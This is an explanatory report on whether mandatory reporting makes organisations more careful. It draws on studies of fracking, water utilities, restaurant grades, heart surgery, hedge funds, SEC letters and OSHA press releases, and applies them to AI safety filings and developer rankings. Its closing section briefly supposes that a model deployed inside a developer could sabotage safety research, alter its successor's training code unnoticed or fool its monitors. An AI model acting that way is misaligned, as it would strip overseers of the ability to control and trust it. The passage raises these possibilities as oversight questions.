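Fracking companies pump water, sand and chemicals underground at high pressure to release oil and gas. From about 2010, many American states made them disclose each new well's location, operator and chemicals. Leuz reported that pollution fell most where there were local newspapers and environmental groups. The full study, *Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025), explains how the researchers established that pollution fell and why they attribute the fall to disclosure.

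The researchers combined records of 154,324 wells in 16 states with more than 325,000 measurements of river and stream water from 2006 to 2019. They looked for four salts common in fracking wastewater. States introduced their disclosure rules at different times, so the researchers could repeatedly compare areas with fracking to nearby areas without it. Salt concentrations fell by between 9% and 14% after the rules took effect, although the result for bromide was generally not statistically significant.

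Several checks support the link to fracking:

- Other kinds of water pollution, which fracking does not typically cause, showed no such fall.
- Salt levels didn't fall significantly in areas that had only conventional drilling, which the rules did not cover.
- Salt levels usually spike between 91 and 180 days after drilling starts, when a new well produces a lot of wastewater. After the rules, the spikes were 22% smaller.

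Companies also had fewer spills and leaks. They drilled slightly fewer new wells, but this explained only about 14% of the improvement, according to an earlier draft that Leuz summarised. Most of the improvement came from companies handling each well more carefully.

The researchers also found that public pressure grew soon after the rules took effect. Local newspapers wrote more about fracking's effects on the environment, anti-fracking groups gained volunteers and there were more protests. Water quality improved most where this happened, even though salt in a river is hard to trace to a particular company. Residents could threaten the whole industry's permission to operate without proving which company was responsible.

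The drillers did not take the water measurements, so they couldn't improve the result by changing what they reported. The study's weakest point is that states chose when to require disclosure. Growing public anger about fracking in a state could have led to both the disclosure rule and cleaner drilling. Bonetti and colleagues tested for this, and for the effect of other fracking rules introduced in the same period, and concluded that neither explains the result. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since the estimated range has changed between drafts. An earlier version, *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* (2023), put it at 9% to 17%.

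The largest effect was in drinking water. In 1996 Congress required American water suppliers to send their customers a yearly report on contaminants and any violations of drinking-water rules. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger utilities, which had to mail the report directly to customers, reduced their violations by 30% to 44%. Households usually can't switch suppliers, but they can complain to their own supplier or to local politicians.

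This figure needs more caution than the others. It comes from a single state, and large utilities differ from small ones in ways that could affect how quickly they improve. It is also based on the number of recorded violations, which suppliers can partly control.

### Organisations can improve the figures without becoming safer

Suppose a water supplier breaks the rules if more than 5% of its samples in a month contain bacteria. If 3 of its 50 samples do, the rate is 6%, which is a violation. If it takes ten more samples and all are clean, the rate drops to 5% and the violation disappears, although the water is the same. *Sampling out*, a study of more than 500 Massachusetts water systems from 1993 to 2003, found that suppliers did something like this. The systems that stood to gain most from extra samples were the most likely to take them, and there would have been significantly more violations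 without them.

Extra sampling would distort Bennear and Olmstead's result only if the large utilities did more of it once they had to mail their reports. But that possibility makes a fall in violations less convincing than a fall in illness would have been.

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness then fell by 20% compared with the rest of California, and the study became one of the best-known arguments for public disclosure. It seemed to show that the grades led customers to avoid low-scoring restaurants and owners to clean their kitchens, and that fewer people fell ill as a result.

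Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the result with more complete data and found that it did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before grading began. If a county normally has 100 cases a year and an outbreak raises that to 125, cases fall by 20% when they return to normal. If cases elsewhere in the state stayed level, a difference-in-differences analysis would count that entire fall as an effect of the grades, even if the grades had done nothing. Ho and colleagues found the same apparent effect in other Southern California counties that had not changed how they graded restaurants.

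The grades may still have made kitchens cleaner, but the best evidence that they prevented illness no longer holds. The improvement in hygiene scores is also hard to interpret, because inspectors more often gave scores just above the cut-off for a better grade once they knew the public would see the grades. Jin and Leslie found this themselves, as Christensen and colleagues note.

Public reporting seems to have done harm in heart surgery. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass operations, by hospital and by surgeon. A surgeon can lower this rate by operating better, or by turning away patients who are likely to die. If a surgeon has 90 ordinary patients, of whom 1% die, and 10 very sick ones, of whom 15% die, the overall death rate is 2.4%. Turning away the very sick patients would lower it to 1% without any improvement in the surgery.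 The states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient may notice risks that the adjustment misses.

In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used national records of elderly heart patients to compare these two states with the rest of the country. They found that surgeons and hospitals had become more selective. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, but overall, care became more expensive and health outcomes got worse, particularly for the sickest. The researchers concluded that the report cards had harmed patients, at least in the short run. They could see this only because they followed everyone with serious heart disease, including patients whom surgeons turned away.

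### Five conditions

The cases can be compared on five conditions that might make public reporting work. The outcome must be measurable, and the published figures must be comparable between organisations. Some audience must be able to act on the figures. The information may also need to be new, and someone outside the organisation should measure the result.

| Case | Result | Measurable outcome | Comparable figures | Audience able to act | New information | Independent measurement |
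|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety | 11% fewer citations, 13% fewer injuries | Yes | Yes | Investors | No | Partly |
| British emissions | About 8% lower, then fading | Yes | Yes | Rivals, perhaps investors | Partly | Yes |
| American emissions | 7.9% lower | Yes | Yes | Rivals, legislators | Yes | No |
| Fracking | 9–14% less salt in water | Yes | Partly | Local press and campaigners | Yes | Yes |
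| Drinking water | 30–44% fewer violations | Yes | Yes | Customers, voters | Mostly no | No |
| Restaurant grades | No reliable fall in illness | Yes | Partly | Diners | Yes | Yes |
| Heart surgery | Worse outcomes, especially for the sickest | Yes | Partly | Patients, referring doctors | Yes | Yes |

New information seems the least important of the five. Injuries fell even though the records mine owners had to publish were already online. Making those records harder for managers and investors to overlook was apparently enough.

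Comparable figures seem to matter more. Greenhouse gas reports let managers rank themselves against rivals because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere. Surgeons' death rates are harder to compare because they depend on who the patients are, and surgeons exploited this. Restaurant scores depended partly on how inspectors marked restaurants near the cut-offs.

The audience for the reports differed from case to case and was often not the general public. In the American emissions programme, the most attentive readers seem to have been other companies in the same industry. Campaigners had more influence in the case of fracking, where the harm was local and people knew which rivers to worry about. A reporting rule can therefore work with few readers if those readers matter to the company.

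Independent measurement differs from the other four because it lets outsiders find out whether companies have become more careful, though it doesn't necessarily make them so. The fracking study is convincing because the drillers had no control over the water data. The drinking-water study is less convincing because the suppliers took the samples. Independent data on patients revealed the failure in the restaurant and heart surgery cases.

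Seven cases are too few to show which conditions are necessary. Meeting most of them is not sufficient, since restaurant grades did so and still have no proven effect on illness. The sample is also skewed, because researchers could only study cases with measurable outcomes. Reporting may work less well, or just differently, where harm can't be measured.

### AI safety reports meet few of the conditions

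For frontier AI, the hardest condition to meet is a **measurable outcome**. Mines have enough injuries for researchers to detect a fall of 13%. The catastrophes that SB 53 is meant to prevent are so rare that a developer could be careless for years without causing one. A year without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that reporting has made developers more careful. Researchers can count smaller incidents, safety tests or delayed releases, but these are indirect measures. The number of recorded incidents can rise because developers have become better at noticing them.

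AI safety reports also lack **comparable figures**. Because SB 53 sets no standard tests, a developer can look safer by choosing tests its model is likely to pass, much as surgeons chose patients who were likely to do well. Developers also can't easily learn where they rank. Much of the fall in greenhouse gas emissions seems to have come from organisations learning where they ranked.

AI developers' safety reports have, in part, **an audience able to act** on them. No town is exposed to a frontier model the way a riverside town is exposed to fracking. But the few frontier developers follow each other closely and care about future legislation. If rivals and legislators were the readers who mattered in the American emissions programme, they may matter here too. The comparison is only suggestive, because power plants were not racing each other to release new products.

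AI safety reports clearly contain **new information**, such as the results of tests that developers ran before release. The reports meet this condition better than the mine safety records did, though the mining case suggests that new information matters less than the other conditions.

AI developers' safety reports mostly lack independent measurement, because developers run most of the tests themselves, much as water suppliers took their own samples. By contrast, federal inspectors visit every underground mine in the United States at least four times a year. The EU's AI Office can demand access to models, but California's officials can't. Illinois will require audits, but these will check whether a developer follows its framework, not how dangerous its models are.

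## Does reporting work when only a regulator reads it, or nobody responds?

Much of what AI developers must report is never made public, including the summaries of risk from internal use that California requires and the full Model Reports that go to the EU's AI Office. Researchers know less about confidential reports than about public ones, and what they have found is less encouraging. In two cases where they could compare them, companies changed little while only a regulator read the reports and changed more once the public could read them too.

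In the American greenhouse gas programme, emissions fell only once the figures were public. But the Environmental Protection Agency had never taken enforcement action under the programme, so companies had little reason to fear what it would do with their reports.

A stricter regulator might have had more effect on its own. To find out, researchers have to separate the effects of filing a report with an authority, being inspected by it, and having the exchange made public. That is difficult because new rules often introduce all three at once.

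### Hedge funds improved without routine inspections

Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds for institutions and wealthy people. *Hedge Fund Regulation and Fund Governance* (Honigsberg, 2019) examines three changes in US regulation of these funds. In December 2004, the SEC told most unregistered funds to register. A court struck down the rule in June 2006, and funds could withdraw their registration. In June 2011, after the financial crisis, the SEC made registration compulsory again.

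Every year, a registered fund had to file a public form that its managers signed under penalty of perjury. The form covered conflicts of interest, past offences and whether an independent accountant audited the fund. It did not oblige the fund to behave better, and a fund with no auditor, for example, usually only had to say so. Registration also brought compliance rules and inspections, although the SEC examined only 11% to 18% of advisers (the firms that manage the funds) each year.

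Honigsberg tested whether registration made hedge funds report their returns more honestly. Hedge funds often own assets with no clear market price, so a manager can turn a small loss into a small gain by valuing them generously. She looked for funds with suspiciously few small losses. Over 30 months, for example, a fund might report four months with losses of between 0.5% and 1%, four with gains of up to 0.5%, and none with losses of less than 0.5%. That gap is unlikely to be chance, so she would flag the fund. She gave a separate flag to funds with unusually high returns in December, which suggest that the manager held back some of the year's earlier gains to use later.

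The table shows the average number of flags per fund in the 30 months before and after each rule:

| Funds | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2004: newly registered | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 2004: already registered | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 2011: newly registered, full regulation | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 2011: new to reporting, disclosure only | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 2011: already registered | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Newly registered funds improved relative to the comparison funds both times, but in 2004 more than half of the difference arose because the comparison funds got worse. Honigsberg found the same deterioration in foreign funds outside American regulation, so market conditions probably caused it. The evidence from 2006 is weaker. Funds that withdrew from registration misreported more relative to other funds, but this result disappeared when she compared them with closely matched funds.

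Under the 2011 rules, funds whose advisers managed less than $150 million in the United States had to file the public form but were exempt from routine inspections and compliance rules. They improved about as much as the fully regulated funds, so disclosure seems to have worked without routine inspections.

The study can't show that inspections add nothing. In a comparison of 61 matched pairs, the disclosure-only funds improved by 0.06 flags less than the fully regulated ones, with a margin of error of about 0.25. That margin is about as large as the whole improvement, so inspections could have contributed a great deal or nothing. In *Regulatory Oversight and Return Misreporting by Hedge Funds*, Dimmock and Gerken studied the 2004 and 2006 changes and found larger effects where SEC examiners had more experience and where funds were closer to an SEC regional office. Investors can read a public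 form anywhere, so distance probably mattered because of the examiners.

Honigsberg's study did not test confidential filing either, because anyone could read the form. Fully regulated advisers with more than $150 million in American assets also had to give the SEC confidential information about their portfolios. There is no sign that this second filing made their returns more honest, but the study was not designed to detect such an effect.

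Funds told Honigsberg that once they had to disclose publicly whether they followed best practice, they became more likely to follow it. Her data on auditors support this. After the 2011 rule, 17% of the newly registered funds that already had an auditor switched auditors, all to one of the four largest firms, while none of the comparison funds switched. Funds that hired their first auditor had the largest fall in flags and attracted more money from investors.

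Reporting returns more honestly mainly improves legibility, because investors can see more accurately what a fund has earned. Hiring an auditor is closer to carefulness, because the fund has changed its own checks as well as its figures.

### The SEC's letters worked better once the public could read them

The SEC reviews every listed American company's reports at least once every three years and may send a *comment letter* asking the company to explain or correct something. Outsiders used to be able to see these letters only by filing a freedom-of-information request. In 2004 the SEC unexpectedly announced that it would publish them all. The rules companies had to follow stayed the same.

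Duro, Heese and Ormazabal describe what happened next in *The Effect of Enforcement Transparency*, a summary of their study posted on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They used letters about annual reports from 1998 to 2013, and obtained the older ones through freedom-of-information requests. For each company, they compared how strongly the share price reacted to earnings announcements in the 360 days before a review began and in the 360 days after. A stronger reaction suggests that investors find the figures more informative. If an earnings surprise of a given size moved the share price by 2% before the review, a 10% stronger reaction means it moved the price by 2.2% afterwards.

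The reaction grew by about 10% after public reviews and did not clearly change after private ones. Companies also relied less on accounting estimates that managers can adjust, and were less likely to have to correct their accounts later. The effect was stronger in companies with more long-term institutional investors, who read financial reports closely. This suggests companies took the SEC's questions more seriously when their investors could read them too.

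This result bears on confidential AI filings because the SEC was already reading companies' reports and asking questions about them before 2004. A company that ignored the questions risked more frequent reviews or even enforcement action. Even so, the researchers conclude that the private letters had a weak effect.

However, all the private reviews in this comparison came before the change and all the public ones after it, so anything else that affected company accounts in those years could have contributed. The SEC's letters also became shorter and covered fewer topics, and the agency employed relatively more supervisors. Duro and colleagues could not rule out that the SEC was doing its job better because outsiders could now judge its work.

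### Publicity also changes the regulator

A similar change in banking shows more clearly that publicity affects regulators. After hundreds of American savings banks failed in the 1980s, Congress in 1989 required regulators to publish their enforcement orders against banks. An order might require a bank to hold more capital or stop making a certain kind of loan.

Kleymenova and Tomy (2022) found in *Observing Enforcement* that regulators issued more orders and intervened sooner after the change. Chicago Booth, the business school where Tomy works, reports from the 2020 draft that regulators became 40% more likely to act in counties with high newspaper circulation and acted 31% faster there. Local newspaper circulation does not affect a bank's finances, so the regulators were probably worried about their own reputations.

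The orders also became harder to follow once the public could see them. The average order became 46% longer and contained more standard legal wording, and a reader needed another five and a half years of education to understand it.

Banks that received a public order were also 36% to 45% more likely to fail than banks that had received a private one before the change, because depositors read about the orders and withdrew their money. Some of those banks might have recovered if the orders had stayed private, but others may have been beyond saving, and failing earlier could have limited the damage.

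These results are less certain than the hedge fund results because the law came during a banking crisis, which itself gave regulators a reason to act sooner. Kleymenova and Tomy examined the crisis and changes in competition as alternative explanations. The link with newspaper circulation also supports their interpretation, since a national crisis alone would not obviously make regulators act faster where more people read the news.

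### Workplaces improved when a neighbour was in the news

The psychological experiments on implicit scrutiny tested individuals, but the best evidence on companies comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began routinely sending press releases about employers with serious violations to local newspapers and trade magazines. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) studied how the press releases affected workplaces they did not name.

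OSHA generally issued a press release when an inspection's fines reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. A workplace fined $39,000 is probably much like one fined $41,000, but only the second was likely to appear in the local paper. Johnson could therefore compare what happened near the two kinds of workplace, almost as if OSHA had chosen at random which to publicise. Employers couldn't try to stay just below the cutoff because OSHA had not announced it.

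A press release reduced violations at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres by 73%, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. Johnson's 2017 draft reports a drop of 1.7 violations, which implies a fall from about 2.3 to 0.6. The effect weakened with distance but extended up to 50 kilometres. Fewer workers were also injured, so these employers had become more careful.

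Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve as much as one press release. His 2017 draft put the figure at 40 or more, so the estimate seems to depend heavily on his method. Either number is large for an agency that, with its state counterparts, inspects less than 1% of American workplaces each year.

The employers that OSHA had not named apparently improved because they did not want to be named next. Company lawyers told a former head of the agency that their clients worried more about its press releases than about its fines. Starbucks stopped buying from a maker of food flavourings a week after OSHA issued a press release about the company.

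Johnson found large improvements in places with strong trade unions and none where unions were relatively weak. In slides from a 2022 talk, he also reports larger effects in areas with strong local newspapers. The effect of publicity seems to depend on whether someone can use the information against the employer. For example, workers who read about a neighbouring employer's violations may demand safer conditions if they can bargain or strike. The American Economic Association points out that press releases about violations may become less effective as unions and local newspapers decline.

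Johnson's study is only indirect evidence about reporting, because these employers had not filed reports. They feared that an inspector would find violations and tell the newspapers. A company that files a report chooses what to put in it, and may have much less to fear if nobody can check it.

### Some conduct improves only while someone is watching

Two other well-known studies are about observation, though they can seem to support reporting. Many American air-quality monitors run only on certain days, on a public schedule. In 2021 Eric Zou used satellite data to show that the air near such monitors was dirtier on days when they were off. In 2017 Michael Barnett and colleagues found that patients admitted to American hospitals during the weeks of unannounced accreditation inspections were less likely to die than those admitted in the weeks before or after.

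Nobody in either case improved because they had to write a report. The monitor measured the air directly, and the inspectors were in the hospital, where they could see what was happening at the time. The reader of a report learns only what its writer chose to record, usually some time later. A developer's staff may therefore behave differently while an outside evaluator is testing a model, but that doesn't mean a quarterly summary has the same effect.

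Both studies suggest that a brief period of attention may lead to only a brief period of care. A developer that had to summarise its internal risks every three months might do most of its checking in the two weeks before each summary was due. Continuous records, such as logs of who used a model and for what, would make this harder to hide than a summary would.

### What this means for confidential AI filings

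The table compares the two main confidential filings for AI with the closest cases from other industries.

| Report | What the regulator does or can do | Who else can read it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas figures, before publication | Automatic checks, possible fines | Nobody | No significant change |
| Greenhouse gas figures, after publication | Automatic checks, possible fines | Everyone | Emissions 7.9% lower |
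| Hedge fund form, disclosure only | No routine inspections | Everyone | Far fewer suspicious returns |
| SEC comment letters, before 2004 | Reads company reports and asks questions | Nobody, except on request | No clear change |
| SEC comment letters, after 2004 | Reads company reports and asks questions | Everyone | Investors react about 10% more strongly to earnings |
| California internal-use summary | Can't inspect the model | Nobody | Unknown |
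| EU Model Report | Can demand access, fine and order recalls | At most a summary | Unknown |

California's summaries lack the features that seem to have helped elsewhere. Developers can't compare themselves with rivals, newspapers can't write about the results, and the Office of Emergency Services can't inspect a model to check a summary's accuracy. If the summaries make developers more careful, it will probably be because staff learn something while writing them or expect an official to ask difficult questions.

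The EU's Model Report has a better chance of working because it is more detailed and the AI Office has stronger powers. But the SEC's private letters seem to have had little effect, even though the SEC could follow up on them. Developers will take the AI Office's powers seriously only if they think it might use them.

Johnson's study suggests that a regulator could make confidential filings more effective by publicising a single violation. If California's Attorney General sued one developer for a false statement, the others would hear about it the same day. There are so few frontier developers that the case might affect all of them, not just the nearest ones. Employees might also react, because leading AI researchers can easily find other jobs and so have some of the bargaining power that union members had in Johnson's study. But they can use it only if they know what their employer did.

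California has also made it harder to find out whether confidential filing works. Duro and colleagues could study the SEC's private letters only because they could request them, but SB 53 bars such requests for both the summaries and the incident reports.

### How an unread filing could keep its effect

A filing can influence a developer even if no official opens it, as long as the developer doesn't know that. A developer that does know may still worry that someone will read the filing later, perhaps in court after an accident. That worry gives it a good reason not to lie, but less reason to look for problems.

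Silence gradually gives the regulator away. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that California's officials study its summaries and that they file them unread. It expects officials who study the summaries to ask a question about 30% of them. These numbers are invented. After *n* summaries with no questions, the developer should put the chance that anyone is reading at

0.7^*n* ÷ (0.7^*n* + 1).

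The developer's estimate of the chance that it has a serious reader is 41% after one unanswered summary, 19% after a year of unanswered quarterly summaries and 5% after two years. In the earlier illustration of when care is worthwhile, a developer that wrote clearly took care only if it put this chance above 10%. Here it would stop taking care after the seventh unanswered summary, in less than two years.

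The speed of the decline depends on how often the developer expects attentive officials to question its summaries. If it expected them to question only 10%, silence would be weaker evidence that nobody was reading, and reaching the same point would take 21 summaries, or more than five years. The developer could also find out much sooner, for instance if a former official told it that nobody reads the summaries.

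A single well-informed question would show the developer that someone is reading its summaries. An office with few experts could therefore make better use of them by choosing some summaries at random and questioning those closely than by skimming every one. The questions would have to be about substance, because a request to correct a date wouldn't show that anyone had read the summary carefully.

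Existing research gives little idea of how long the effect would last. Honigsberg's figures are averages over 30 months, so they would not show whether the effect faded after the first year. The British emissions rule reduced emissions for only about two years, even though those reports were public.

### Can the receiving offices understand what they receive?

An attentive reader without the right expertise may still miss the problem. The SEC received eight complaints about the fund manager Bernard Madoff, who was running one of the largest frauds in history. Honigsberg notes that the agency opened two investigations and carried out three examinations without finding the fraud. Madoff had reported losses to his investors in only 16 of 215 months, an extreme case of the pattern Honigsberg used to detect misreporting.

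AI filings are harder to judge, because an official has to work out what the developer's tests could have missed, which takes experience running such tests. Dimmock and Gerken's finding about experienced examiners suggests that officials with this experience could also make developers more honest, because developers would expect them to notice more.

California's Office of Emergency Services has hired at least one person who knows the field. Michael Chen worked on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie study of SB 53, at the University of Oxford before joining the Office. Two other contributors to the study have since gone to Anthropic and OpenAI, so the state is competing for experts with the companies whose filings it receives. *Trust but Verify* says California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and it treats which incident reports officials should examine first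 as an open question for the state.

What an office's staff do with the filings would be a better measure of its capacity than how many staff it has. Both California and the EU could publish how many filings they received, how many they questioned and how often a developer changed something as a result, without revealing what any filing contained. California's annual report will not supply these figures, because it covers incident reports and not the summaries of internal risk. Publishing them would also put some pressure on regulators. In the banking case, regulators acted sooner once the public could see their work.

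## How much can outsiders learn from AI developers' safety documents?

Most overseers never see the confidential filings, so they have to judge developers by public documents. Outsiders can learn from these which severe risks the leading developers test for and roughly what the developers found. They can learn much less about how the developers ran the tests, what result would stop a release, and how staff use the models inside the company. When a developer revises its safety framework, readers often can't tell from its own summary which promises it has changed.

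Several groups of researchers have scored developers on their openness or safety practices. The scores measure different things, and no single score shows whether a developer is careful.

### The transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has tracked developers since 2023. ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose AI model.) University researchers give each company a score out of 100 for what it discloses about its main model. They use 100 indicators, which range from the sources of the training data to the model's effects on the economy. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compare the latest edition with the earlier ones:

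| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers searched for the other six |

The rise in 2024 came largely from a change in method, as the researchers began asking companies to submit reports. The companies then published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company the researchers had also scored in 2023 published some. Because the companies were responding to precise questions, the rise doesn't show that they would have volunteered this information.

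The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers also changed the criteria. According to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), they added indicators and made several old ones more demanding. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four came in the bottom half. Two of them, xAI and Midjourney, scored 14 each. Without those two, the average would have been about 45.5 instead of 40.7.

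Some companies did become less open. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the research team, reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Tougher criteria might explain why Amazon lost 2 points and Anthropic 5, but they probably don't fully explain the much larger falls at Meta and Mistral. Meta released its Llama 4 model without a technical report, and Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies, disclosed how much computing power and energy it used in training, but it did not in 2025.

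A high score shows that a company discloses a lot about many subjects, most of which have little to do with catastrophic risk. IBM earned its 95 partly by describing its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it. That description is useful to someone investigating copyright or bias, but outsiders can learn little from it about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A company can also score well without being careful. In 2024, for example, several companies became more transparent without changing anything they did, by disclosing that they used no human labour to create training data.

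Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all placed in the middle of the 2025 ranking. They were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that the researchers scored. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, publishing a ranking may improve the worst companies more than the best.

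### What the safety frameworks promise

The transparency index covers everything a company discloses about its main model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers only safety frameworks and what they commit developers to do. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they published their reasoning and the passage behind it, so readers can check the score themselves.

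The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores are partly to be expected, because the researchers compared a young industry with nuclear power. To see what was realistic for AI companies, they also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, so developers could promise much more than they do without inventing anything new.

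The gap between the combined score (75%) and the median (20%) was widest for risk governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. Most companies scored zero for having a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Banks ordinarily have both, so the difficulty of measuring AI risk doesn't explain their absence.

For an overseer, the vague wording may matter more. Every company scored below 25% for defining the most risk it would accept. In their frameworks, companies rule out "severe" or "unacceptable" risks without saying how likely or how large a harm would have to be, and say they "may consider" a pause. Outsiders can tell whether a developer has kept a promise to pause when a model reaches a stated score on a named test, but almost anything the developer does is consistent with a promise to consider pausing when risks become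 severe. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be better at helping developers manage their own risks than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company followed it. A careless company could therefore score well by copying its competitors' best paragraphs, while a short framework would get a bad score even if the company behind it was careful. The scores also go out of date, as at least six of the twelve companies have published new versions of their frameworks since the study came out, and SaferAI has updated its ratings.

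### Grades that combine openness and care

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a broader aim and grades nine companies in six areas. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the fourth edition, published in July, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, and a panel of seven experts assigned the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta received a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

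These grades combine how careful a company is with how much it tells outsiders. The "Current Harms" area includes evidence about conduct, such as how models perform on safety benchmarks and how companies responded to serious incidents. "Information Sharing" covers what companies publish, and one of its ten indicators is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Since the overall grade is an average of the six areas, a company could raise it by becoming more careful or just by telling outsiders more.

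The experts also had difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor safety practice. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this problem and says it had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful. When the experts assessed how companies treat whistleblowers, some found too little evidence to evaluate DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Faced with the same lack of information, others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation at these companies.

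Small differences between grades mean little. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. The institute also lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

Anthropic came first in both this index and SaferAI's, but the results are not independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to assess safety frameworks, although its own experts did the grading. Anthropic was only in the middle group in the transparency index. The two safety assessments are more useful to an overseer for judging severe risks, and the transparency index is more useful for learning about training data.

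### Tests before and after safeguards

Overall scores can hide a missing fact that an overseer particularly needs, such as what a model can do without its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that block harmful questions and answers. They can test a model before adding these safeguards, after adding them, or both.

The difference matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose testers give each of two models 100 dangerous requests and count how many it answers usefully.

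| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Before safeguards | 80 | 5 |
| After safeguards | 3 | 3 |

Suppose two models seem equally safe when tested with safeguards, but Model A is far more dangerous than Model B without them. A reader who sees only the results after safeguards can't tell that Model A would become the more dangerous model if someone stole the weights and removed the safeguards, or phrased requests to get past them. To a reader who sees only the results before safeguards, Model A looks alarming even though ordinary users can hardly get anything dangerous out of it. That reader also can't tell whether the developer's safeguards work.

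*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (March 2025), a position paper that examined leading developers' disclosures, argues that companies should report safety tests of their models from both before and after adding safeguards. It found that companies rarely tested both versions, that their methods differed, and that they often reported results too vaguely to inform policy. The leading companies seem to have improved since then. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now document tests on "helpful-only" models, which are trained to follow instructions without refusing. Its experts found little of substance to assess at most other companies.

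The paper recommends requiring developers to give both sets of results to approved government bodies. That would protect sensitive details, since a public description of exactly what an unprotected model can do might help someone misuse it.

### Test methods too vague to judge

Even when a system card gives a result, readers may not know what it means. Suppose a developer reports that its model succeeded at 10% of the hacking tasks in a test. If the testers gave it one attempt at each task, the result may say little about an attacker who can try again and again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

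1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65, or 65%.

The same model could therefore score 10% in one system card and 65% in another. The score also depends on which tools the model could use and how skilfully the testers wrote its instructions. A reader who knows none of this can't compare the model with a rival's, or with the same company's previous model.

Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish the results of risk tests but often say too little about the methods for outsiders to reproduce the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A model that has seen the test questions during training may do well by remembering the answers. This would make it look more capable than it is in a test of dangerous skills, and could make it look safer in a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

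Documentation is less detailed for many models that people can download and run themselves. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded of these models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Almost all of them had a model card, and 75.2% had sections about safety. But those sections often contained only general warnings, such as that the model may generate harmful content, with no details of how it was tested or under what conditions it failed.

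More popular models did not have better safety documentation. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety-related terms in the documentation, while the identity of the developer mattered much more. Users' choices of model apparently do not push developers to document safety. Counting terms is a crude measure, however, because a model card can mention biological weapons without reporting any tests. Most of the models are also much less capable than those the new laws cover, so the results don't show how well frontier developers document safety.

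Outsiders do have one advantage with downloadable models, which is that they can run their own tests.

### Models used inside the company

Outsiders know least about how developers use models internally. Staff use them to write code, generate training data and evaluate other models. A model with access to the company's systems could sabotage safety research or insert weaknesses into the code used to train its successor.

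The law already requires some reporting on internal deployments, but Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what facts a developer must provide. SB 53 requires summaries of the risk assessments, and the Code calls for a description of how the company has used the model and expects to use it. A developer could give that description in one sentence, saying that its staff use the model for coding and research.

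Charnock and colleagues propose more precise questions, including these:

| Subject | Question for the developer | What the answer would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from those the public can use? | Whether the company has a much more capable model in use |
| Use | For how long do models usually work without human direction? | How far a mistake could spread before someone noticed |
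| Use | What share of changes to the training system does a human expert review? | Whether a model could alter its successor unnoticed |
| Safeguards | Has anyone tested whether the model can fool its monitors? | Whether the monitoring deserves trust |
| Governance | Which internal uses does the company prohibit? | What would count as a violation |

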